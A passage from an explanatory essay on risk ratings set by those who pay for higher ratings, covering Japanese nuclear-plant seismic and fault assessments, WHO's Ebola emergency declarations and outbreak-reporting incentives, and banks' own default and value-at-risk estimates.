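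These findings concern the company's attitude over many years and do not show what Muto was thinking on 31 July 2008. The closest evidence is a statement to prosecutors by Kazuhiko Yamashita, a manager responsible for earthquake safety, who said the company feared having to halt the plant until it had built defences. An earthquake had already shut the company's largest plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. Muto denied putting the work off, and the judges at his trial doubted parts of Yamashita's statement. There is strong evidence that TEPCO had a motive, but moderate evidence at best that the motive decided this question.

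Prosecutors twice declined to charge TEPCO's executives, but a citizens' panel overruled them. In 2016 court-appointed lawyers charged Muto, his superior Ichiro Takekuro and the former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata with professional negligence resulting in death and injury. The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in 2019, and the Tokyo High Court upheld the acquittals in 2023. Katsumata died the next year. On 5 March 2025 the Supreme Court made the other two acquittals final, holding that the men could not have foreseen a tsunami higher than the 10-metre site.

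Shareholders suing on TEPCO's behalf had more success at first. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13.3 trillion yen. The court considered the 2002 forecast reliable enough to require action and thought TEPCO could have made the important buildings watertight in time. The Tokyo High Court reversed the ruling on 6 June 2025, and the shareholders appealed to the Supreme Court.

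The judges in the criminal case reasoned that only a shutdown would have been sure to prevent the accident, so the forecast had to be strong enough to justify one. The High Court took a similar view in the shareholders' case. Requiring stronger evidence for costlier measures fits the cost-loss model, but the judges' reasoning leaves out cheaper measures such as watertight doors, which weaker evidence would have justified in 2008. The acquittals also concern what individuals could foresee and whether they committed a crime, so they do not necessarily endorse the 5.7-metre figure.

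### Tsuruga 2 and the rewritten borehole records

After Fukushima, Japan set up a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), and stricter rules took effect in July 2013. One rule forbids key safety facilities on top of an active fault. A fault counts as active if the operator cannot rule out movement since roughly 120,000 to 130,000 years ago. Where the evidence for that period is unclear, the operator must look back about 400,000 years. This rating is precautionary, and the obligation attached to it is unusually severe, because an owner can strengthen a building against a higher estimate of shaking but cannot move a reactor off a fault.

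Japan Atomic Power, whose only business is nuclear plants, owns Tsuruga 2 on the Sea of Japan coast. An active fault runs about 250 metres from the reactor building. The dispute was over a smaller fault, called K, which geologists had exposed in a trench some 300 metres north of the reactor. To restart Tsuruga 2, the company had to show that K either had not moved recently or did not continue under the reactor.

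Some of the evidence came from boreholes. Geologists drill out cylinders of rock and record what they see at each depth, including whether the crushed material in a crack has hardened or is still soft, which can be a sign of more recent movement. In February 2020 NRA officials noticed that the company had changed dozens of these descriptions between submissions without telling them, in some places from "unconsolidated" to "consolidated". That December they inspected its Tokyo head office, according to a Mainichi story collected in the University of Chicago's *Featured Topics*. The NRA suspended its review in 2021, resumed it, and stopped again in 2023 after finding more errors.

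Japan Atomic Power said that staff had replaced descriptions made by eye with results from a microscope and had not meant to mislead anyone. Replacing a worse measurement with a better one can be proper, though a careful geologist would record both. The company had also admitted to more than a thousand other mistakes in its paperwork, which makes carelessness a more plausible explanation. Any pressure here would have affected the data that reached the regulator. The company had an obvious stake, but the evidence that this led staff to change the records is weak, since no public email or testimony links the two.

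The NRA rejected the restart on 13 November 2024, its first refusal under the 2013 rules. It based its decision on the geology, finding that the company had not ruled out that K had moved recently or that it continued beneath the reactor. The rejection therefore does not prove that the fault is active, or that the rewritten records concealed an active one. The regulator may also be too ready to reject restarts, because it does not bear the cost of an idle reactor. Japan Atomic Power still wants to restart Tsuruga 2 and began further surveys in 2025.

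### How Chubu Electric chose its earthquake waves at Hamaoka

The evidence is much stronger at Hamaoka, a coastal plant about 200 kilometres west of Tokyo, where seismologists expect a very large earthquake from the Nankai Trough. Its owner, Chubu Electric, shut down the last running reactors in 2011 at the government's request. The company built a 22-metre sea wall and applied to restart Unit 4 in 2014 and Unit 3 in 2015.

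For the restart, Chubu needed the NRA to accept a design basis ground motion, the strongest shaking the plant must be built to withstand. In September 2023 the NRA approved an estimate with a peak acceleration of 1,200 gals (981 gals equals the acceleration of gravity), TerraDaily reported. On 5 January 2026 Chubu disclosed that its staff had selected the earthquake data by a different method from the one they had described to the NRA, and that the estimate might be too low.

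Chubu Electric set out the details that March in its *Report on Inappropriate Matters in Setting the Design Basis Ground Motion* (2026). Nobody knows exactly how a fault will break, so engineers simulate the same earthquake repeatedly with different random numbers. Each run gives a slightly different wave. Chubu had told the NRA that for each scenario it produced 20 waves and used the one closest to their average, which it called the representative wave.

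By about 2012, staff were producing many batches (for example, 100) of 20 waves each and submitting the batch whose representative wave they wanted. The NRA saw a genuine set of 20 waves, with the representative genuinely in the middle, and had no way of knowing about the other batches.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that the representative waves from different batches average 1,300 gals and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 50. Someone who makes one batch has about a 2.3% chance of getting a wave below 1,200 gals, but someone who makes 100 has a 90% chance of getting at least one.

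From 2018 staff used a second practice that was harder to defend. They pooled all the waves, around 2,000 in the company's example, in a spreadsheet and kept those that stayed within the plant's existing design curve, which describes how strongly structures of different kinds would shake. They picked a suitable wave from these, then chose 19 others to go with it so that their pick would appear closest to the average.

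The NRA's questions seem to have prompted this change. In 2016 it asked Chubu to look harder at a geological structure near the plant, later named the A-17 fault, which the company did not at first regard as an active fault it needed to consider. Chubu conceded the point that June. In May 2018 the NRA told it to calculate the shaking from A-17 and to assume that earthquakes could start shallower than the 8 kilometres it had been using, and Chubu changed the depth to 5 kilometres. It could no longer leave the fault out or place it deeper, and the first practice no longer produced a suitable wave, so staff began to assemble batches by hand.

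Contractors' records showed the first practice in at least 105 of 225 cases and the second in only three, although staff remembered using the second in about 80. In another 40 cases, staff had reused choices from a related scenario, which can be technically justified because two versions of the same earthquake should be comparable. Chubu could not yet classify the remaining 77. In September 2026, a committee of outside lawyers found improper practices, including false explanations and concealment, in at least 208 of the 225 cases, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026).

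### The effect on the design earthquake

It is still unclear how far this lowered the design earthquake. Chubu Electric's *Design Basis Ground Motions at Hamaoka* (2024), a set of slides, attributes the figure of 1,200 gals to a separate method, which estimates shaking from an earthquake's size and distance, and not directly to the selected waves. The strongest wave from the simulated faults was just below that figure, at 1,173 gals. By choosing mild waves, staff could avoid results far above the existing curve, which would probably have forced the company to design for stronger shaking.

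Kamisawa (2026), in *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion*, suggests that this was the aim. He writes for a Japanese anti-nuclear group and calls his explanation a guess, but the company's own account of its method supports it. For some of the largest scenarios, in which several faults break together, staff kept only waves within a limit such as 1.1 times the design curve. They then checked their preferred wave with the people responsible for making buildings and equipment earthquake-resistant. This means that the people at Hamaoka who should have designed for the hazard estimate they were given helped to decide it.

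The pressure therefore mainly affected the selection of model output, and the regulator then received misleading data. The lawyers' committee also found distortion in the choice of where to join the two calculations in Chubu's method, one for rapid shaking and one for slow shaking. For the A-17 fault, staff chose a point that left out a part where the acceleration of buildings would have been larger, according to a passage quoted in *Behind Chubu Electric's Misconduct, a Fixation on Restarting Reactors* (Okada, 2026).

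In March Chubu said that it had not established what figure a proper selection of waves would have produced. That figure might have required expensive reinforcement, or it might have been close enough to 1,200 gals to change little.

### Why staff did it, and how it came to light

A lower estimate of shaking could reduce the cost of reinforcement and shorten the building work, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026). The committee gave more weight to the delay in restarting the plant. Senior managers had made an early restart a main business target and harshly reprimanded the team handling the application over the slow review, according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026). The committee did not link the president or the chairman directly to the manipulation. It said the staff had their own theory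 of why their conduct was justified, so some may have believed that the plant was safe and the review was the problem.

From August 2018, members of the company's department responsible for the estimates pointed out several times that the documents for the NRA did not describe the real method, but nobody corrected the documents. Whistleblowers raised the matter in 2019 and 2021, and senior management dismissed their concerns, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026).

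The NRA learned of it from an outside tip in February 2025, more than a year after it had accepted the 1,200-gal estimate. It began questioning Chubu that May. Chubu staff told the company's president that they could explain everything technically. In October the NRA asked for the contractors' original reports, and the following month the department admitted internally that it could not reasonably explain what was in them. Chubu informed the NRA on 18 December. NRA officials later found that staff had rewritten 69 of the 225 data sets after the questioning began, and that in some cases Chubu had selected from nearly 30,000 waves, according to Jiji Press.

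The evidence of motive is unusually good because it includes the selection rule itself, the consultation with the designers, warnings from colleagues and an attempt to alter the records. The committee was working for Chubu, which had little to gain from such findings. Okada notes, however, that the committee avoided the words "fabrication" and "falsification". The NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, called the conduct fabrication, according to Adnkronos' *Japan NRA Blasts Chubu Electric over N-Plant Data Fraud*.

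Chubu announced on 14 September 2026 that it would withdraw both restart applications, and its president and chairman left at the end of the month. In October it said it would book a special loss of 380 billion yen. *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026) reports that on 26 November the company gave the industry minister an improvement plan and announced disciplinary action against seven former executives. It asked the former head of its nuclear civil engineering department to return half of two years' salary. The company still intends to apply again.

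The NRA had never run the calculations itself. At a parliamentary hearing on 24 November, the Communist lawmaker Kotaro Tatsumi cited the committee's report to argue that Chubu's staff had feared an independent check above all, and that one would have deterred some of the misconduct. Yamanaka replied that the NRA was considering requiring companies to keep important data traceable but would not run its own analyses, according to *Regulator Should Run Its Own Analysis* (2026), an article in the Communist Party's newspaper, Shimbun Akahata.

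A second measurement would have needed to cover only some of the cases. Improper practices affected 208 of 225 cases, so a regulator that picked one at random had a 92% chance of finding them, though it would have needed to rerun several to rule out chance. The contractors' reports were even more revealing, but the NRA did not ask for them until October 2025. Under Yamanaka's proposal, Chubu's next application will give inspectors better records to check, but only the company will run the simulations, as before.

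## Declaring an international health emergency: Ebola in 2014 and 2019

At Hamaoka, the company that would have paid for stronger defences also estimated the earthquake hazard. Disease outbreaks are rated by a separate body, the World Health Organization (WHO), and most of the cost of its highest alarms falls on the country with the outbreak. Other governments restrict travel and stop buying the country's goods, though no rule requires this and WHO usually advises against it. But WHO depends on its member states for money, access and information, so it has reason to care about their losses.

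### What the International Health Regulations require

The International Health Regulations bind all of WHO's member states. The current version dates from 2005, two years after the epidemic of SARS, a deadly respiratory disease. Health authorities in the Chinese province of Guangdong told Beijing about unusual pneumonia cases in November 2002. China did not inform WHO until February 2003 and kept WHO's teams out of Guangdong until April, according to *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2007). By May 2003, SARS had infected 7,000 people in 30 countries.

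A government must now notify WHO within 24 hours of concluding that an event may be an international emergency. A few diseases, such as smallpox, always qualify. Officials must report any other event that meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread abroad, or it could lead to travel or trade restrictions.

WHO's Director-General then decides whether to declare a "public health emergency of international concern", or PHEIC, normally after hearing from an Emergency Committee of outside experts. To qualify, an event must be extraordinary, endanger other countries through the international spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response. The Director-General must also assess the risk of "interference with international traffic", a phrase that matters in the 2019 case.

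The formal consequences of a declaration are mild. WHO issues recommendations, such as screening travellers leaving the affected country, but cannot enforce them. It also can't punish other countries that go further than it advises, though they are supposed to have scientific grounds and explain them to WHO. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), independent experts whom WHO appointed to review its response, reported that during the West African epidemic more than 40 countries interfered significantly with travel or trade beyond WHO's recommendations, and very few informed WHO.

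### West Africa, March to August 2014

WHO announced on 23 March 2014 that Ebola had broken out in Guinea. Two days later, a memo to its Africa director listed several bad signs. The virus was new to the country, health workers were dying, and reports of infections had come from neighbouring Liberia and Sierra Leone. The disease had also reached Guinea's capital, Conakry.

By mid-April at least 100 people had died in Guinea. An Ebola expert in WHO's Africa office wrote to headquarters in Geneva that "what we see is the tip of an iceberg" and asked for half a dozen experienced responders. In public, one WHO spokesman said the outbreak was no different from earlier ones, but at a press conference that month the organisation called it unprecedented.

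In early June the epidemic became the largest Ebola outbreak on record, passing one in Uganda that had infected 425 people in 2000. On 4 June Lucien Manga, a WHO scientist, told Sylvie Briand, who ran the epidemic diseases department in Geneva, that senior staff in Africa had proposed declaring an international emergency. Briand replied the next day that a declaration would not help control the disease and could hurt the affected countries. She thought other kinds of diplomacy might work better for the time being.

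On 10 June Briand, her superior Keiji Fukuda and others sent a memo to the Director-General, Margaret Chan. They warned that cases might soon appear in Mali, Ivory Coast and Guinea-Bissau. They also advised that declaring an emergency, or even convening a committee to discuss one, "could be seen as a hostile act".

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) activated its emergency operations centre on 9 July. Later that month, a man fatally ill with Ebola flew from Liberia to Nigeria. On 30 July, the international president of Doctors Without Borders, Joanne Liu, urged Chan to use her authority. Chan declared the emergency on 8 August, after nearly 1,000 people had died. The epidemic eventually caused more than 28,600 cases and killed 11,325 people, according to Think Global Health.

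### The leaked emails and WHO's reply

Most of this chronology comes from internal documents that the Associated Press (AP) obtained and published in March 2015. CBS News' *Political considerations delayed WHO Ebola response, emails show*, which carries the AP's investigation, reports that staff worried about angering African governments, damaging their economies and interfering with the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca.

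Briand defended the delay to the AP, saying that for developing countries a declaration was "sort of a death warrant you're signing". Bruce Aylward, who led WHO's Ebola work, said that people had responded to the declaration by restricting travel when they should have sent staff and money. Countries did restrict travel, but they also sent or promised help after the declaration. The United States committed up to 3,000 troops, Britain and France promised clinics, and Cuba sent more than 400 health workers. Michael Osterholm, an infectious disease specialist at the University of Minnesota, compared WHO's reasoning to not calling the fire department for fear that its trucks would disturb the neighbours.

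WHO's official reply went further than Briand's. A spokeswoman said that "political considerations did not play a role" and that people had misinterpreted the documents, CTV News reported. In internal talking points drafted after the epidemic had peaked, WHO offered a technical reason. It said that people crossed the borders between Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone so freely that it gave little weight to spread among the three. It had needed to see whether countries without this constant movement were at risk, and that became clear only when the sick passenger reached Nigeria.

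This is a narrow reading of the definition, which covers the risk to other countries and makes no exception for porous borders. The 10 June memo had listed three more countries where cases might appear. WHO could answer that all three border Guinea, but the reasons given in the June messages that the AP quoted are mainly diplomacy and economic harm.

In its first report, the review panel still could not explain why warnings from May to July had not produced an adequate response, according to Medical Xpress' *Experts denounce WHO's slow Ebola response* (2015). In its final report in July 2015, the panel called the delays in declaring the emergency "significant and unjustifiable" and said that independent and courageous decision-making had been absent in the early months. It listed worries about trade and the economy among the causes, though it called them understandable.

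### Other explanations for the delay

WHO had poor data because surveillance was weak, families hid cases, and organisations used conflicting definitions of a case. Some of the gaps may also have had an economic cause. Guinea's health ministry shared only confirmed cases and deaths, not suspected or probable ones. Pierre Formenty, one of WHO's leading Ebola specialists, wrote in a trip report that the ministry wanted to "minimize artificially" the outbreak to reassure foreigners working in the mines. A government spokesman denied that Guinea had hidden anything, and there are honest reasons to count only laboratory-confirmed cases. If Formenty was right, fear of the economic cost of an alarm lowered the figures before they reached WHO. Even so, by June the known cases already exceeded those of any previous Ebola outbreak, and WHO's staff in Africa thought they justified a declaration.

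WHO had also been burned by an earlier alarm. It declared an emergency over H1N1 influenza in 2009, and critics accused it of exaggerating when the disease proved milder than many had feared. In the decision model, a rater who pays for false alarms will wait for stronger evidence, whatever happens to the affected country's trade. The panel thought this criticism contributed to the delay. However, WHO declared an emergency over polio in May 2014, a month before the emails about Ebola, so the experience of 2009 had not made it unwilling to declare anything. (Polio may have been an easier decision, because governments had been trying to eradicate it for decades.)

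WHO's outbreak department had also shrunk by about 20% in 2013, and the organisation was dealing with polio and MERS, a respiratory disease, at the same time as Ebola. Previous Ebola outbreaks had been small, which made this one easier to underestimate. The panel found that warnings from experienced staff either did not reach senior leaders or did not impress them. These problems could explain much of the delay in April and May, but less of the delay after 10 June, when senior officials presented Chan with the option of a declaration and advised against it.

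The emails are good evidence that the cost to West African countries affected the advice, since officials wrote them at the time and expected them to stay private. They are weaker evidence that this cost determined when the emergency was declared, because several other pressures also encouraged delay. The messages the AP quoted also came from Chan's staff and do not record her own reasoning.

Chan could also have raised the alarm without declaring an emergency. Fidler (2015), in *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations*, points out that a Director-General can alert the world just by convening the Emergency Committee. Chan had convened it nine times over MERS without ever declaring an emergency. Fidler criticises the panel for focusing on the declaration and not explaining why she had not taken this smaller step. One reason may be that her staff, according to the memo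 of 10 June, expected even a meeting to cause offence.

### Three refusals and a declaration, 2018–2019

Another Ebola outbreak began in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) in August 2018. This time WHO convened the Emergency Committee early. On 17 October 2018, 12 April 2019 and 14 June 2019, the committee advised against declaring an international emergency, and each time the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did not declare one. By June 2019 the outbreak had affected over 2,100 people, and two had died across the border in Uganda.

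At a press conference on the June decision, the committee's acting chair, Preben Aavitsland, said there was "really nothing to gain" from a declaration but "potentially a lot to lose", because it might prompt travel or trade restrictions that would severely harm the DRC's economy, Malay Mail (2019) reported. The committee also considered the risk of international spread low, and health officials said that declaring an emergency to raise funds would misuse the process, according to Medical Brief. The response was short of money at the time. The DRC's health minister welcomed the decision as a sign that his country's efforts were effective, Medical Xpress (2019) reported.

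Many specialists disagreed with the committee's decision not to recommend a declaration. *The politics of PHEIC* (2019), a Lancet editorial, reported that most people had reacted with surprise. Gostin (2019), a global health law expert at Georgetown University, argued that the committee should have recommended a declaration because other countries were showing no urgency and had left WHO and a few charities to fight the disease. On 17 July, days after a case appeared in Goma, a large city on the border with Rwanda, the committee changed its advice and Tedros declared the emergency. He ended it on 26 June 2020.

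Whether the June decision was under-rating depends on what a PHEIC is. If it is a measurement, the refusal is hard to defend, because Ebola had crossed a border, the outbreak was one of the largest ever, and foreign organisations were already helping to fight it. Aavitsland called the outbreak an emergency for the DRC and perhaps its neighbours but "not a global emergency". However, the definition requires a risk to other countries, not to the whole world. Whether anyone would gain from a declaration isn't one of its criteria either.

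If declaring a PHEIC is a public action, like sounding a siren, then a responsible committee has to consider how people will react. The regulations give this view some support because they require the Director-General to assess the risk of interference with international traffic, which could mean disruption from the disease, from other countries' reactions, or both. The committee's reasoning was also less self-interested than that of a company like Chubu Electric. Its members would not have lost money from trade restrictions, and the people who would have were mostly the same people whom Ebola threatened. By making the country poorer, restrictions might also have left it less able to fight the outbreak.

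The committee was open about its reasons, and Tedros said publicly that the outbreak remained an emergency. But most people see only whether there is a declaration, and from that they can't tell whether the experts thought the danger was small or the likely reaction too damaging. The refusal in June combined a judgement about Ebola with a forecast of how foreign governments would react, so the level no longer described only the hazard. It is fair to call this under-rating by the wording of the definition, though not concealment. It may even have been the better choice for the DRC, if the committee was right that a declaration would achieve little.

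### Whether governments hide outbreaks

A country that reports an outbreak can lose a lot of trade and tourism. When Peru reported cholera in 1991, its neighbours immediately banned its food. Malani and Laxminarayan put the loss of food sales and tourism at $790 million, far more than the epidemic cost Peru in health care and lost work. Most estimates put India's losses from the 1994 plague outbreak in Surat at well over $1 billion. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, and within days Britain, the European Union and the United States restricted travel from southern Africa. Such losses overstate the cost of reporting, because some tourists and buyers would have avoided a country with a visible epidemic anyway.

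The 2007 paper sets out the government's choice as a simple inequality. Let *L* be what a full epidemic would cost the country, *p*₀ the chance of one if the government keeps quiet, *p*₁ the smaller chance if it reports and receives medical help, and *S* the loss from other countries' restrictions. The government reports when

*S* ≤ (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L*.

Suppose an epidemic would cost $5 billion and foreign help would cut its probability from 30% to 10%. Reporting would be worth $1 billion to the government, which would accept restrictions as costly as those Peru faced. If the help only cut the probability to 20%, reporting would be worth $500 million and the government would do better to stay silent. The inequality doesn't include deaths in other countries, so a choice that suits the government can be bad for the world.

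*Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2011), the published version of this work, finds that restrictions other countries impose because they fear an undetected outbreak can encourage reporting, since a country that has already lost trade has less to lose by being honest. Better diagnostic tests may not increase reporting, because they make a reported outbreak more believable and so trading partners react more strongly to it. Rumours and other informal sources are less likely to discourage governments from reporting.

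The best data concern meningitis in Africa. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) uses the case counts that 54 African countries reported to WHO between 1966 and 2002. The incentives to report changed twice in that period. After an outbreak during the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to have a $55 vaccine, which many could not afford. Saudi officials reportedly concentrated on travellers from countries with meningitis, so a government that reported cases could make the journey harder for its citizens. In 1996 WHO and its partners began to supply subsidised vaccine to countries that could show they had an epidemic, so reporting became a way to get help.

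The share of countries reporting any meningitis fell about 5 percentage points a year faster under the Saudi rule than before it. Once vaccine became available, the share rose by about 6 points a year relative to the original trend. Reports of measles, which neither policy affected, showed no similar changes. When Laxminarayan and colleagues used measles as a comparison, the rise remained clear but the fall became smaller and less certain.

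Both policies followed large outbreaks, so another explanation is that fewer countries may have reported meningitis after 1987 because fewer had it. Laxminarayan and colleagues checked this by sorting the countries into three equal groups by how many cases they had reported between 1966 and 1979. They reasoned that if the Saudi rule had led to more vaccination and less disease, reporting should have dropped even among the countries with the most cases. It dropped much less there than in the other two groups, where governments with few past cases could plausibly claim to have none. WHO also introduced a standard reporting method along with the vaccine programme, but that should have increased reporting most in the "meningitis belt", 21 countries with a history of epidemics, and reporting increased more outside it.

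Laxminarayan and colleagues caution that a study of this kind can't prove causation. They also found a larger fall in Muslim countries than in non-Muslim ones, as one would expect of a rule about pilgrims, but the non-Muslim group seems to have included only about six countries. Overall, this is moderate evidence that governments report less when reporting is costly and more when it brings help. The total number of reported cases did not fall significantly under the Saudi rule, so the outbreaks that went unreported were mostly small. Missing small outbreaks still matters for a new disease, because every epidemic starts as one.

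### The "pandemic emergency" level and the 2026 declaration

The 2015 review panel had recommended a new level below a PHEIC so that WHO could alert the world earlier. WHO's members eventually added a level above it, the "pandemic emergency", through amendments to the regulations that took effect in September 2025. A pandemic emergency is a PHEIC in which a communicable disease is spreading widely across several countries, or is at high risk of doing so, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and cause serious social and economic disruption. The new level could reduce the pressure on WHO, because it can now declare a PHEIC and say at the same time that the event is not a pandemic emergency.

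On 17 May 2026, Tedros declared an emergency over a new Ebola epidemic in the DRC and Uganda after consulting both governments. According to WHO (2026), this was the first time a Director-General had declared an emergency before convening a committee. The committee met two days later and agreed with him.

WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) goes through the definition part by part. The DRC had 246 suspected cases, and two patients in Kampala with no apparent connection had tested positive within 24 hours. Eight of the first 13 samples were positive, which suggested the outbreak was much larger than detected. No approved vaccine or treatment existed for this species of the virus. WHO treated the uncertainty as a reason for concern, whereas in 2014 poor data had contributed to the delay.

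WHO also advised countries not to close their borders or restrict travel and trade. The next day, the United States began barring many foreigners who had recently been in the DRC, Uganda or South Sudan, according to CDC's *What Travelers Need to Know About Returning to the United States*. Jordan followed on 19 May and Canada on 27 May, and in July the United States stopped its own citizens in the DRC from returning on commercial flights until they had spent 21 days in a third country, Polity (2026) reported. The DRC's health minister called the bans discriminatory and unsupported by science but admitted that his country's first response had been inadequate, according to The Washington Times (2026).

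The new top level did not prevent restrictions on the DRC, although governments might have imposed the same bans once they heard of Ebola in Kampala, even without a declaration. The episode also shows that WHO can declare an emergency quickly even when the likely cost is high. Strong evidence may have made the decision easier than in 2014, and Tedros praised both governments for their frankness.

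Most of the delay in 2026 came before WHO had a decision to make. Think Global Health found that the outbreak was five times larger, by suspected cases, when laboratories confirmed it than the West African outbreak was when WHO announced it. WHO's prompt declaration did not stop the outbreak. The DRC had reported over 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths by 24 November, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026), and the emergency remains in force. Fighting in the region has hampered the response, so the death toll is not a fair test of what a declaration can achieve. But the death toll gives some support to Briand's view in 2014 that declaring an emergency would not by itself control the disease.

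### Lower levels, penalties and compensation

An alert level below a PHEIC might still help by causing a smaller reaction, but only if foreign governments and businesses distinguish between the levels. Briand and her colleagues thought in 2014 that affected countries would resent even a committee meeting, so those countries could have resisted an intermediate alert too.

The panel also asked the committee that was about to review the regulations to consider penalties for countries that impose unjustified restrictions. Fidler thinks this is unrealistic. Few international agreements have such penalties, earlier proposals for them failed, and the governments that broke the rules in 2014 would have to accept penalties against themselves. He adds that those governments felt little obligation to follow the rules on travel when WHO and the affected countries had failed to do their part.

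Compensation for reporting addresses the cost more directly by offsetting some of *S*. The meningitis vaccine programme compensated countries with vaccines, and reporting rose after it began. The panel suggested insurance that would pay out when a health crisis damaged a country's economy, with payment triggered by WHO's assessment of the risk. This would attach a new obligation to the rating and give the insurance's funders a reason to want a lower rating. The World Bank set up an insurance scheme for epidemics in 2017, but it did not pay out for the DRC's 2018–2020 outbreak because its terms required at least 20 deaths in a second country.

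The sums would also have to be large. Three days after the declaration, WHO's emergency fund had released $3.9 million for the 2026 response, about 0.5 per cent of what Peru lost in 1991. That money pays for fighting the disease, not for lost trade. The 2025 amendments also created a mechanism to help countries finance outbreak preparations, but it does not compensate them for trade lost by reporting an outbreak.

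## Banks that measure their own risk

Regulators let many large banks estimate the riskiness of their own loans and trades, and a formula turns those estimates into the amount of capital each bank must hold. A bank can therefore calculate what a higher risk estimate will cost, whereas a government that reports an outbreak can only guess how much trade it will lose. The bank both rates the risk and bears the cost of a higher rating, as Chubu Electric did at Hamaoka. Banks produce so many of these estimates that researchers can test them statistically without waiting for a scandal.

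Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its shareholders, and it absorbs losses before depositors and lenders do. Bankers consider it expensive because shareholders expect a higher return than lenders do. If a bank has too little capital and fails, much of the harm falls on others, including taxpayers and customers. In the decision model, the bank pays all of *C* but bears only a share of *H*.

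### How a default estimate becomes a capital requirement

The rules on bank capital come from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors whose agreements governments write into their own law. Its first agreement, in 1988, gave each broad type of loan a fixed risk weight, the percentage of the loan that counts when regulators calculate how much capital a bank needs. Banks had to hold capital equal to at least 8% of their weighted total. Ordinary company loans had a weight of 100%, so a $100 million company loan required $8 million of capital.

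The second agreement, Basel II, published in 2004, let banks replace the fixed weights with weights based on their own estimates. The most important estimate is the probability of default (PD), the chance that a borrower will, within a year, fail to repay as agreed. With its supervisor's approval, a bank can also estimate how much of the money owed it would lose after a default.

The formula starts by converting the PD into the share of similar borrowers that would default in a downturn so severe that it should happen once in a thousand years:

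severe-year default rate = N[(G(PD) + √*R* × G(0.999)) / √(1 − *R*)].

N is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the proportion of a bell curve below a given point, and G is its inverse. R describes how strongly companies tend to fail together, and regulators set it between 12% and 24%, depending on the PD. The bank subtracts the PD from the result, because its ordinary income should cover the losses of an average year. It then multiplies the difference by the share of the loan it would lose in a default and by an adjustment for the length of the loan.

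Take a $100 million loan with two and a half years to run, on which the bank would lose 45% in a default. If the bank puts the PD at 1%, the severe-year default rate is 14.0% and the capital requirement is

45% × (14.0% − 1%) × 1.26 = 7.4% of the loan.

If the bank puts it at 0.5%, the requirement is

45% × (9.8% − 0.5%) × 1.33 = 5.6% of the loan.

| Estimated PD | Severe-year default rate | Risk weight | Capital for a $100 million loan |
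|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.0% | 92% | $7.4 million |
| 0.5% | 9.8% | 70% | $5.6 million |
| 0.25% | 6.4% | 49% | $4.0 million |
| Fixed weight, no estimate | – | 100% | $8.0 million |

Halving the estimate cuts the capital by about a quarter. If shareholders' money costs the bank 8 percentage points a year more than borrowed money, the lower estimate saves about $145,000 a year on this loan, or $145 million on $100 billion of similar loans.

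The evidence rarely shows which of the two estimates is right. If a bank has 200 such borrowers and the true PD is 1%, it should expect two defaults a year, but it has a 40% chance of seeing one or none. A credit analyst who prefers 0.5% may sincerely believe that figure and can defend it for a long time.

Banks have usually measured the risk of the shares, bonds and derivatives they trade by value-at-risk (VaR), the loss a bank expects to exceed on only a small, stated proportion of days. A one-day 99% VaR of $10 million means the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in a hundred. It doesn't indicate how large those losses would be. Regulators have used VaR to set how much capital banks must hold against trading losses, and banks also use it to set internal limits. A trader who exceeds a limit must reduce positions or get permission to keep them.

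### JPMorgan's new model, January 2012

JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's spare deposits. Its London traders also held a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. In January 2013 the bank published a review of the portfolio's losses, and in March the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a much longer report.

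In January 2012, as the traders added to their positions, the office's VaR rose until it pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. (JPMorgan used a 95% VaR for this purpose, so losses should have exceeded it about one day in twenty.) Senior executives, including the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, agreed to raise the limit to $140 million until the end of the month. The email asking for their approval said the office had developed an improved model that would cut its VaR by 44%.

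The bank's model reviewers approved the new model on 30 January. Under the new model, the office's VaR for 27 January was $66 million, compared with $132 million under the old one. This ended the breach without the traders having to sell anything. By the end of March they had expanded the face value of the portfolio's contracts from $51 billion to $157 billion.

The new model ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets, and staff copied figures from one to the next by hand. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reports that the bank's review found a formula error that lowered the VaR. The modeller had meant to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. If a rate rose from 1.0 to 1.1, the spreadsheet gave a change of 4.8% instead of 9.5%. This made rates look about half as volatile as they were. The reviewers could not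 determine exactly how much the error reduced the VaR.

JPMorgan went back to the old model on 10 May and corrected the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The portfolio had lost about $6.2 billion by the end of the year.

The bank's explanation is fairly plausible. The traders thought the old model overstated their risk, new international rules required the bank to update its models anyway, and work on the replacement had begun in 2011, before the breach. But the review also acknowledged that the breach created pressure to approve the model quickly, which may have made the reviewers more willing to overlook its practical problems. The Senate subcommittee concluded that the bank had rushed the model into use. The email to Dimon supports this conclusion, because it presented changing the model as part of the solution to having too much risk.

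The formula error was probably innocent, but because it halved the VaR, the traders had no reason to look for it. If it had doubled the VaR, the office would have been far over its limit and somebody would have searched for a mistake that day. Honest mistakes that favour whoever bears the cost can therefore last longer than mistakes against them, and a bank's estimates can end up mostly too low even if nobody sets out to cheat.

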